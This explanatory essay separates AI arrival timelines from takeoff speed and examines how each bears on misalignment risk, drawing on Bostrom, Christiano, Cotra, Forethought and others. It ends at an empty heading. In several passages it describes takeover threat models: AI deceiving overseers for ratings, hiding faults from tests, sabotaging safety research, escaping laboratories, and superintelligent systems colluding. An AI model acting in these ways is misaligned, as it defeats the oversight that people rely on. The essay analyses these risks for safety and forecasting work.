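# Short AI timelines and fast takeoff: two different claims in arguments about misalignment risk

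## What are AI timelines and takeoff speed?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a specified starting level to a far higher one, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Both terms come from a decades-old discussion about what would happen if machines did most of the thinking that people do. Forecasters usually give timelines for one of two milestones. Transformative AI is AI that can do most of people's cognitive work, or change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human professionals across nearly all cognitive tasks, although writers differ widely on how capable it must be. Superintelligence is a level beyond both, at which AI far surpasses people at nearly everything.

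The two terms often appear in arguments about misalignment risk, the chance that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, with catastrophic results. For example, a system trained to earn high ratings from its overseers might learn that deceiving them earns higher ratings than honest work. Someone would notice and fix the problem in a weak system, but the overseers may not get the chance if the system is better than they are at planning, persuasion and engineering. People who think this danger is large often claim both that advanced AI will arrive soon and that it will improve very quickly once it arrives. A person can accept either claim while rejecting the other.

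### An arrival date and a duration

Let T be the date when AI first reaches a starting milestone, and let D be the time it then takes to reach an end milestone. If the starting milestone is AGI and the end milestone is superintelligence, then superintelligence arrives at T + D. A short timeline is the claim that T is near, and a fast takeoff is the claim that D is small. The value of one does not determine the value of the other, as four invented cases show.

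| AGI arrives (T) | Takeoff lasts (D) | Superintelligence arrives | What the world looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | six months | July 2028 | Governments and companies much like those of the mid-2020s meet AGI in winter and superintelligence by summer, faster than most legislatures pass a law. |
| January 2028 | ten years | January 2038 | AGI catches most people unprepared, but they then live and work alongside it for a decade while it improves. |
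| January 2045 | six months | July 2045 | Researchers and officials have two decades to get ready, and then the whole transition happens in half a year. |
| January 2045 | ten years | January 2055 | A child born in 2025 is about twenty when AGI arrives and thirty when superintelligence does. |

Someone can predict that AGI will arrive in 2028 without saying whether superintelligence will come that summer or ten years later. It is also possible to predict a six-month takeoff without saying in which decade it will happen. The arrival date and the length of takeoff are therefore logically independent. They could still be correlated, as height and weight are, because the same facts about the technology may affect both.

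### How to measure a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, he asks how long it will take to get from human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent machine. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of the competing usages, quotes his end point as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. On that scale, the six-month takeoff in the table is moderate, and the ten-year takeoff is on the border between moderate and slow. "Fast" now commonly means months or less, and "slow" can mean a few years.

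Bostrom also offers a simple model of what sets the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and from then on optimization power rises as the system gets smarter. In the simplest version, optimization power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, so intelligence grows exponentially. A thousandfold increase in intelligence, however measured, then takes about ten months if the doubling time is a month, and about ten years if it is a year. The equation doesn't include the calendar date, although the date may affect both optimization power and recalcitrance.

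*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post from a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, argues for measuring takeoff speed by how much work on aligning AI people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than by clock time. If better tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, a one-year takeoff would allow a century of work at the present pace. But as a commenter on the post pointed out, nobody knows how much work alignment needs, or how much people would raise their output in a crisis. Clock time is easier to measure, although it is less informative about safety.

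Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, replaced Bostrom's two levels of intelligence with shares of human work. His takeoff runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and rearranging workflows.

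Bostrom's takeoff starts at human-level AI, which is roughly where Davidson's ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's central estimate as about three years for his own interval, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The same forecast is therefore a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's measure and, if significantly superhuman AI counts as the end point, a year or less by Bostrom's. If D is Davidson's interval, then T has to be the date of the 20% milestone, and AGI arrives near the end of the takeoff.

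### Capability and impact

Davidson's definition concerns what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. He separates capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. AI able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work might go largely unused while firms reorganise, workers resist and regulators deliberate. Impact takeoff would then be slower than capability takeoff. Davidson thinks this is more likely if AI does what people want, but he expects the reverse if it does not, because misaligned systems that saw a way to take control would no longer wait for anyone to deploy them.

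In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by its economic impact. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

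If output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%, it multiplies by about 2.4 over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If it instead grows by 3%, 3%, 5% and 20% and then by 100%, it has risen by only a third when the explosive year begins, so the takeoff is fast. The test measures how much warning there is before that year, so even a "slow" takeoff can change the world beyond recognition in half a decade. Christiano's two terms don't cover the possibility that world output never doubles within a year, which Barnett calls "no takeoff".

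The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for precedents for a fast takeoff, meaning a doubling in n years with no earlier doubling in 4n years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but records from that period are too sparse for much confidence. The industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

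A flaw in Christiano's test is that it can indicate a fast takeoff even when AI's growth has not sped up. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and notes that the AI part may be too small to affect the total until shortly before it dominates. For example, an AI sector that begins at a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year would add about a tenth to world output over two years. About a year later, total output would have doubled, and the test would indicate a fast takeoff.

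Kokotajlo makes a more basic objection to using gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, to track timelines or takeoff. He argues that people should instead care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return each come some time after AI acquires the abilities that cause them. The abilities and the delays may differ between the two, so anyone who uses GDP as a proxy needs to argue that both match.

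He gives several ways they might not. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but could be well worth the money if it directed a political faction. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which may take years longer than winning a political struggle. Rival states might also keep their best systems off the market. He cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still close to its old trend and did not accelerate much until around 1850.

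Kokotajlo concedes that none of this settles which comes first, and one historical analogy carries little weight. His argument does show that the order is open, which is enough to make GDP an unsafe alarm. He would rather judge how slow a takeoff is by conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give people something to learn from
- whether the leading systems differ from one another
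- whether the public and officials are alarmed about the risk
- whether many projects share the lead
- whether the world has already become strange in other ways

The list is closer to what matters for safety, but it is less precise than Christiano's test, since two observers could look at the same year and disagree about every item. The choice of measure also reflects a disagreement about AI. Christiano expects that before anyone builds AGI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. If he is right, the change will show up in output in time. It may not if weaker systems turn out to matter little or people are slow to deploy them.

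Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also measures takeoff by its effects on the world, but she uses progress in physical technology instead of output. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over roughly the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would bring. At a rate of 1, the pace is unchanged. At 10, a century of progress takes ten years, and at 100 it takes one year.

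In the fast view that Cotra describes, AI research automates itself and produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. Technologies that would have taken people centuries then follow within months, weeks or even days. In the slow view, the feedback loop also requires machines to build chips and factories, so the rise is more gradual and visible earlier, though it still takes only a matter of years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect the rate to stay near 1, with AI making research modestly faster or merely keeping it from stagnating. She considers this rate the main source of disagreement about AI risk. Her measure doesn't require a definition of how "super" a superintelligence is, and because she holds the arrival date fixed, her scenarios differ only in takeoff.

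### Speed and continuity

A takeoff's speed is separate from its continuity, though people often use "slow" to mean "without sudden jumps". Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as one would expect by extrapolating from past progress. He builds on the researcher Katja Grace's method, which measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a score has risen by two points a year and a single new method adds twenty, the discontinuity is ten years.

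Progress can be continuous and still be very fast. A quantity that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year without a single jump. Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. Cotra and Piper suggest in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory that trains AI able to replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over, and that if those AIs did AI research, vastly superhuman systems might follow in under a year.

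A takeoff could also begin with a large discontinuity and still be slow. For example, one unexpected idea might take AI from well below human level to human level in a week, but getting from there to superintelligence might take twenty years of hard work.

Extrapolation is a loose standard for judging whether a trajectory is continuous, because the result depends on which stretch of the past the forecaster projects. Barnett notes that technological progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so an observer who projected the old rate forward would have been badly wrong, even though the change took decades. Some people are dissatisfied with the vocabulary and have proposed other terms. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" for the shape of the curve, and a participant in that discussion leaned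 towards "long duration" and "short duration" for the time takeoff takes.

People often use "fast" to also imply that a single project will pull away from everyone else. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this kind of "hard" takeoff, in which one system quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with him about how widely the growth from machine intelligence would spread. People came to associate Hanson with slow takeoff, although he thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, as Barnett points out.

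### Where the clock starts

All of these yardsticks need a starting point, and moving it changes both T and D. Suppose two forecasters expect AI to do most routine office work under supervision in 2027, match professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks in 2031, and become superintelligent in 2034. The one who calls the 2027 milestone AGI will predict a very short timeline and a seven-year takeoff, while the one who reserves the name for the 2031 milestone will predict a longer timeline and a three-year takeoff. Their predictions differ only because they define AGI differently. If the date of superintelligence stays fixed, a weaker definition shortens T and lengthens D by the same amount.

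Definitions of AGI vary a great deal, and Cotra believes that this affects real forecasts. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version of it in mind, which exaggerates how long they think the takeoff will last. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the turn of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disputed this in Planned Obsolescence. On Ball's view, the takeoff was already under way.

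In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a far stricter milestone: a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without any humans. She judged it plausible within five to ten years. Measuring takeoff from this milestone puts T in the 2030s and shortens takeoff by as many years as T moves later, even if beliefs about the technology stay the same.

For this reason, some writers would drop the term AGI. Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy, suggests naming the specific development relevant to the question, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people for energy and chips. The end point of takeoff also needs a careful definition, although changing it affects only D. For example, a takeoff that ends when AI surpasses the best human experts is shorter than one that ends when AI surpasses all of humanity combined.

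## Which causes of misalignment risk depend on when AI arrives?

If takeoff from AGI to superintelligence takes exactly two years whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2045, any difference in misalignment risk between the two cases comes from the arrival date. With the later date, people have eighteen more years to do research, train specialists and pass laws. They may also build AGI by a different method, and a different company or country may get there first.

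The forum post *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* gives two reasons why a later date could help even if the technology then develops just as quickly. Both assume that people use the extra time. One is that a particular safeguard might be ready before the technology. Someone who thought this was just as likely after a wait of five years as after a wait of fifty would have no reason, on this ground, to prefer the longer wait. The other, more general reason is that people are already doing many kinds of work that reduce risk, and a later date lets them do more of it, including developing norms and forms of governance that nobody has thought of yet.

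### Research that has to happen in sequence

Researchers can divide some work among themselves, such as testing a model for thousands of possible faults. Other work has to happen in order, because each result determines the next question. Suppose that aligning AGI requires 300 researcher-years of testing and also four discoveries, each of which takes three years and builds on the one before. A team of 100 could finish the testing in three years and a team of 300 in one, but neither could make the four discoveries in less than twelve years. If AGI were ten years away, the last discovery would come too late no matter how many people were hired, but delaying AGI by three years would leave enough time.

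Yudkowsky (2013) made an early version of this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* FAI stands for "friendly AI", AI that reliably pursues goals people would endorse. He expected research on friendly AI to depend on mathematics and insight, whereas people could build unfriendly AI by combining many pieces and using a lot of computing power. More money and researchers would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He concluded that slower economic growth was probably good news, and wrote that he would rather have unfriendly AI due in 2055 than in 2035.

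He claims that safety research needs many consecutive years and that it is harder to divide among people than research on AI's capabilities. His conclusion about economic growth depends on both claims, because a slower economy also slows safety research. But if AGI arrives late because it is hard to build, the first claim is enough, since safety researchers get extra years without their work slowing down.

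The second claim has drawn several objections. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help people split up work that would otherwise be done in sequence. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that growth makes research less divided. If each person gets more done in a working life, one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done, and fewer newcomers have to start from nothing. A contributor to the thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites an interview in which Christiano also appears to reject the claim. Capability research has sequential steps too. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis from Epoch AI, lists the need to do experiments and training runs in sequence as a bottleneck.

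These objections do not refute the first claim, although none of these writers measures how many consecutive years alignment needs, which partly depends on what kind of research is still missing. Additional years before advanced systems exist help most if researchers can make progress without those systems. If researchers can learn what they need only by experimenting on systems close to AGI, the earlier years help much less, and the length of takeoff matters more.

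Safety researchers disagree about this. In a 2026 discussion of the post *PSA*, which is about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, one participant argued that theoretical work is in a slump. This participant said that developers had reached today's AI abilities through computing power and trial and error, without a theory of intelligence, and that alignment now advances the same way. Another participant agreed that theory without experiments has a poor record, but thought that experimenting on a superintelligence would kill everyone, so the theory had to come first.

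### More people and more money

If the safety field keeps growing, then the later AGI arrives, the larger the field will be by then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them work on AI risk. According to the note, growth could plausibly continue at a similar pace for another ten or twenty years.

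Growth at a yearly rate g multiplies resources by (1 + g)ⁿ after n years. Eight years separate 2027 from 2035, so the range is:

1.10⁸ ≈ 2.1  
1.25⁸ ≈ 6.0

If AGI arrived in 2035 instead of 2027, a community that grew at these rates would have between 2.1 and 6.0 times the resources. Over the eighteen years to 2045, the factor would be between 5.6 and about 56, so small differences in the assumed rate matter a great deal over long periods. Forethought also notes that the movement could die out, drift from its values or lose its money, and suggests assuming a lower rate to account for this.

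Recent counts suggest that the safety field has grown at or above the upper end of that range. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the organisations he could find and estimated how many full-time-equivalent workers each had. His total for 2025 was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical research. The total rose by about 40% a year, although some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The curve he fitted to technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.

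He estimates that non-technical work grows by about 30% a year, but a straight line fits those data well. A field that adds the same number of people each year grows by a smaller percentage as it gets larger, so projecting 30% growth forward for a decade would be risky.

The totals are also uncertain. One commenter thought McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety, and had missed many academics and Chinese institutes, which would make the totals too low. Another works at a Cambridge research centre that McAleese had entered as 25 full-time workers. This commenter estimated that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI, so counting all 25 would overstate the size of the field.

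Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. This would be a sixfold increase in two years, which would take eight years at a growth rate of 25% a year.

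Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders. The amounts it lists total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another. The second-largest amount for 2026 is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said it was finalising in June.

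Safety funding is of little use until it pays for people who can do the work. Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that organisations take time to hire and expand. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from the same funder, says that hiring one fewer person usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The post is a job advertisement, so it isn't neutral evidence of a shortage, and one commenter said he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million. The funder replied that it didn't yet have the staff to assess some such groups, and that extra spending at others fell below its standard. Forethought expects the same problem on a larger scale if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, because the safety community would be rich but probably couldn't spend most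 of its money effectively in time.

Research also accumulates, so a delay adds more than the growth in the field's size suggests. If McAleese's 600 technical researchers increased by 21% a year from 2025, there would be 4.6 times as many in 2035 as in 2027, but the total researcher-years of work done since 2025 would be about nine times as great.

Even so, six times the resources may not cut the risk to a sixth. People tend to do the most promising projects first, so later ones usually achieve less for the same money. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each doubling of resources removes three percentage points. Growth by a factor of 2.1 to 6.0 is 1.1 to 2.6 doublings, which would lower the risk to between 17% and 12%. If risk were instead inversely proportional to resources, it would fall to between 9% and 3%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on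 the relation between effort and safety, which nobody knows. Extra money also wouldn't speed up a research step that takes twelve years whatever the budget.

*PSA* argues that most safety researchers evaluate what AI can do, assess risks, work on policy or study how misalignment arises, and that very few try directly to make superintelligent systems follow human values or instructions. In the comments, a researcher who considers this an overstatement estimates that a few hundred people work directly on alignment. The estimate includes people who align existing systems, because the researcher expects much of what they learn to apply to more powerful ones. If it doesn't, growth in the field would help less.

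### Laws and institutions

To prepare for AGI, governments have to agree on rules, pass them, hire people who understand the technology and find ways to check whether companies comply. They can start before AGI exists, and its arrival date determines how many years they have. How quickly they can react after takeoff begins is a separate question.

The public bodies that now do this work are young. In McAleese's data, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart date from 2023, and the European AI Office from 2024. He estimated that in 2025 the British institute had the equivalent of 75 full-time staff on AI safety, the European office 50 and the American centre ten. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, the oldest bodies would be about four years old. If it arrived in 2045, they would have had two decades to recruit experts and learn from mistakes. But agencies can also get worse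 over time, by losing their budgets or coming under the influence of the companies they oversee.

Some efforts produce results only over many years. Forethought gives the example of backing candidates for state or junior national office, who may later rise to posts with real power over AI. Other examples are reaching school and university students and helping a strong AI safety community form in China. All of these are much more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than if it arrives in 2027.

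A later arrival would also give officials and the public more experience with weaker AI. By 2035, systems at today's level would have had about a decade to spread through the economy. Governments could use them to make better decisions, and might be quicker to understand the next generation. But AI-generated misinformation could make it harder for people to agree on policy. Forethought weakly expects wider use to do more good than harm.

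### How developers build AGI

The methods developers use to build AGI may depend on when it arrives, and some methods may produce systems that are much easier to align than others. Today's leading systems are language models, which developers first train to predict enormous amounts of human writing and then train further to behave in particular ways. To predict what people write, a model has to learn a great deal about what people want and consider right, and the later training can draw on that knowledge.

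Forethought suggests that this could make the current approach unusually safe. It contrasts language models with a hypothetical AI trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft, which would have learned little about human values before anyone tried to instil them. An early arrival looks safer in this respect, because AGI built soon will probably use something close to current methods, whereas by 2045 developers may have moved on to something else.

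A system can know what people want and still pursue something different, so the argument also requires that further training turn this knowledge into reliable behaviour, including in situations the training did not cover. A later approach would not necessarily be worse, since developers could switch to one whose workings are easier to inspect. The argument is strongest for someone who believes that language models are close to the safest design anyone is likely to find.

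If AI methods changed, a growing field would also help less, because some of its earlier research would no longer apply. This has already happened to some extent. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought the most likely obstacle to friendly AI was the long sequence of research needed to learn how an AI could keep improving itself without losing its goals. By 2025, according to McAleese, most technical safety staff were doing experimental work on topics such as aligning language models and making them resistant to misuse. Researchers with eighteen more years might spend some of them on problems that never arise.

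### Which companies and countries lead

Researchers may discover a good safety method that the leading developer ignores, so the risk depends partly on who that developer is. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought thinks one of today's leading American companies will very probably be the first to build transformative AI. Many members of the safety community work at or closely with these companies, so new safety methods are more likely to be adopted there than at a company or government project without such ties.

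Forethought expects this influence to shrink with time. The field will become more crowded, other companies may overtake the current leaders, and governments may take control of development. Even after years of building political connections, safety researchers would probably find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project than to reach company executives now. If the lead moved to China, safety researchers would have even less influence.

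A handful of companies under one government may find it easier than rival states would to agree on safety standards or to slow down together. But they could also race each other recklessly, especially if they are only months apart and all years ahead of foreign competitors.

Close ties have not made safety a large part of what these companies do. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and says that spending on safety roles is negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems. Her estimate is rough, but it suggests that the influence that would be lost if AI arrived later is already fairly modest.

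### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought relates these causes by describing three worlds that differ in when AI research becomes fully automated. This milestone is narrower than AGI because it covers only the work of improving AI.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Who leads | The world at that point | The safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Much like the present, with little use of AI outside software and no binding international agreements on transformative AI | Rich, but with too little time to spend most of its money |
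| 2035 | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China; new companies or a government project may have taken over | A decade of experience with AI at today's level or above | Larger, with more time to start organisations and train researchers |
| 2045 | The United States and China about equally likely | AI has long been part of the economy and society | Two more decades of research and savings, though perhaps fewer good ways to use them |

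Forethought concludes that the risk of an AI takeover is quite likely lower on longer timelines. More people and institutions will have put resources into preventing one, and researchers will have had eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields such as mathematics, philosophy and cybersecurity. Forethought also expects takeoff to be slower on longer timelines, which would give weaker, trusted AI systems more chance to help supervise stronger ones. It weighs these points against the possibility that today's language models are unusually safe.

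A comparison that holds takeoff speed fixed has to leave out the expected change in takeoff speed. The case for a later date then depends on the extra resources and knowledge, which have to outweigh any safety advantage of current methods. That seems plausible, but it is a closer judgement than Forethought's overall conclusion. Forethought doesn't put a number on takeover risk in any of the three worlds.

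The numbers it does give answer a different question. The note is about leverage, which means how much good a person's efforts would do if a given timeline turned out to be correct. Preventing a takeover does more good if the future it saves would be a better one. Two people at Forethought, Mia and Will, therefore estimated how valuable the future would be on the assumption that no takeover happens. Each multiplied four probabilities: that nobody gains extreme power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society does not go wrong in refining those values or reconciling them with others. For 2027, Mia's estimates were:

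0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

Her figure was 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, although the four probabilities she lists for 2045 multiply to about 0.16. Will's figures were far lower, at 0.044 for 2027, 0.068 for 2035 and 0.043 for 2045. Both rated 2035 highest, mainly because they feared a small group seizing power if AI arrived in 2027 and authoritarian governments having more influence if it arrived in 2045.

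Every figure assumes that AI does not take over, so this is not evidence that a takeover is least likely in 2035. Forethought also says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

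## Which causes of misalignment risk depend on takeoff speed?

Suppose AGI arrives in January 2028, and superintelligence follows either six months or three years later. In both cases, safety researchers will have learned the same things when AGI arrives and the same companies will lead, so any difference in misalignment risk comes from what people manage to do between AGI and superintelligence. If AGI arrived in 2045 instead, people might be better prepared for it, but a six-month takeoff would still leave them only six months before superintelligence.

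### Rounds of testing and correction

Developers make AI systems safer largely by trial and error. They train a system, test it, look for the cause of anything that goes wrong, change the training and test again. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy for early AGI that relies on this process. It prioritizes safeguards, or "bumpers", that would let developers correct course after building or even deploying a misaligned model. If the first attempt produces a misaligned model, the strategy can still work as long as developers have time to try again.

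If it takes four months to find a fault and correct it, the length of takeoff determines how many rounds developers can complete:

three-year takeoff: 36 ÷ 4 = 9 rounds  
six-month takeoff: 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so one complete round

Suppose the first AGI has ten serious faults and each round of fixes removes a third of those that remain. Nearly seven would remain after one round, but probably none after nine. These numbers would be the same whether takeoff began in 2028 or 2045. In practice, systems would also acquire new faults as they became more capable, so developers would have to remove faults faster than new ones appeared.

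Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that they can. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along much of its border in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, leaving time to move French troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that, and France fell. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't redesign its defences between the first and the second. Several readers dispute Yudkowsky's account of the line's purpose, but France did run out of time to respond.

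One commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes the problem in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. Control fails when a system drifts faster than its controller corrects it. On this account, France misjudged both the rate of drift and the rate of correction. In a faster takeoff, AI systems change faster, so developers have to find and correct mistakes faster.

AI may also speed up correction. If it wrote the tests, ran them and analysed the results, and every part of a round became six times as fast, a round would take about twenty days. A six-month takeoff would then allow nine rounds, as many as a three-year takeoff at the old pace. The risk therefore depends on how much better people get at controlling AI for each increase in its power. If a takeoff is fast because AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, that improvement per increase need not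 be any smaller.

But some parts of a round are hard to speed up. Suppose one of the four months is spent watching how a system behaves among real users, and AI makes the other three months of work six times as fast. A round then takes a month and a half, and a six-month takeoff allows four rounds. Even if AI did that work instantly, the month of observation would limit developers to six rounds.

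Safety results may also be harder to check than capability results. Developers can test whether a new training method improves a system's programming by giving it programs to write. But a system that hides its faults might do well on a test for those faults, and a misaligned AI doing safety research could do poor work on purpose. For these reasons, it is risky to assume that safety research will keep up with a fast takeoff, although nobody knows how far behind it would fall.

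The time between weak and dangerous systems could also be too short for even one round. *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to far surpassing every human player. Go is an easy case because the rules are fixed, it is always clear who won, and a program can practise against itself. A system learning to run a company or a laboratory has to wait for results from the outside world.

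### Supervising strong systems with weaker ones

Forethought thinks that the risk of an AI takeover is higher if takeoff is faster, mainly because the most promising ways of preventing one use weaker AI models, which developers trust, to constrain stronger ones. The weaker models can score a stronger model's work during training, monitor its behaviour, protect critical computer systems from attack and help with alignment research. To supervise a stronger model, they need to understand enough of what it is doing to notice when something is wrong.

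A fast takeoff makes it harder to supervise new models with trusted ones, because developers have less time to test each model. Suppose developers have to test and use a model for eight months before they trust it, and six generations of models separate AGI from superintelligence. In a three-year takeoff, a new generation appears every six months, so the newest trusted model is two generations behind the one it supervises. In a six-month takeoff, superintelligence arrives before developers have had eight months with even the first AGI, so they have to supervise superintelligence with models from before AGI.

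Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, expects developers to adopt simple forms of AI supervision without prompting from safety researchers, because people who already use AI to answer questions will naturally use it to check the next system's answers. He is less sure that developers will take these techniques as far as they can go.

A slower takeoff would also provide more time to use human-level AI as a workforce. Forethought notes that once an AI can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting or training them. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, Forethought expects little time to use this labour before superintelligence arrives. *Success without dignity*, an essay about how people might avoid a catastrophe, suggests that aligning roughly human-level systems could be cheap and easy,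 and that aligned systems might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones. It also says that aligning them could plausibly be extremely hard. In that case, a longer period at human level would give developers a large workforce that they couldn't safely use.

### The lead of the first developer

A developer's lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability if takeoff is faster. Suppose capability, however measured, increases a thousandfold at a steady exponential rate during takeoff, and the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Three months is a twelfth of a three-year takeoff and half of a six-month one, so the leader's system is more capable than the rival's by a factor of:

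three-year takeoff: 1000^(1/12) ≈ 1.8  
six-month takeoff: 1000^(1/2) ≈ 32

The difference matters for misalignment because other AI systems may prevent a misaligned one from taking control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), says an AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying to. He thinks people should aim to prevent any single system from gaining this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. This may be very hard if one system can gain a great deal of relative power very quickly, or begins far enough ahead.

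Will, one of the two people who supplied Forethought's estimates, put the probability that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at 90% if AI research is automated by 2027, 75% if by 2035 and 60% if by 2045. These are guesses about countries rather than misaligned AI. They also don't isolate the effect of a faster takeoff, because they depend on the date when AI research is automated, and Forethought expects takeoff speed to change with that date.

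Rivals of similar strength are not a complete defence. Carlsmith points out that people may need one superintelligent AI to defend against a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. If all these systems cooperated, they could have a decisive advantage that none of them had alone. He suggests limiting their ability to communicate secretly, but thinks this would be difficult if they were highly superintelligent.

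AI systems could also disempower people without coordinating. Carlsmith imagines one system escaping from a laboratory and copying itself onto servers in one country, then another doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained control of the first system before the second escapes, but they will have far less chance of doing so if the escapes are only days apart. A fast takeoff makes such incidents more likely to happen close together.

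A lead could also make the leader more careful. A developer three months ahead could stop for three months to work on safety and still finish first. But it would have to know how far ahead it was, and three months is too short for even one four-month round of testing and correction.

### Problems that weak systems never show

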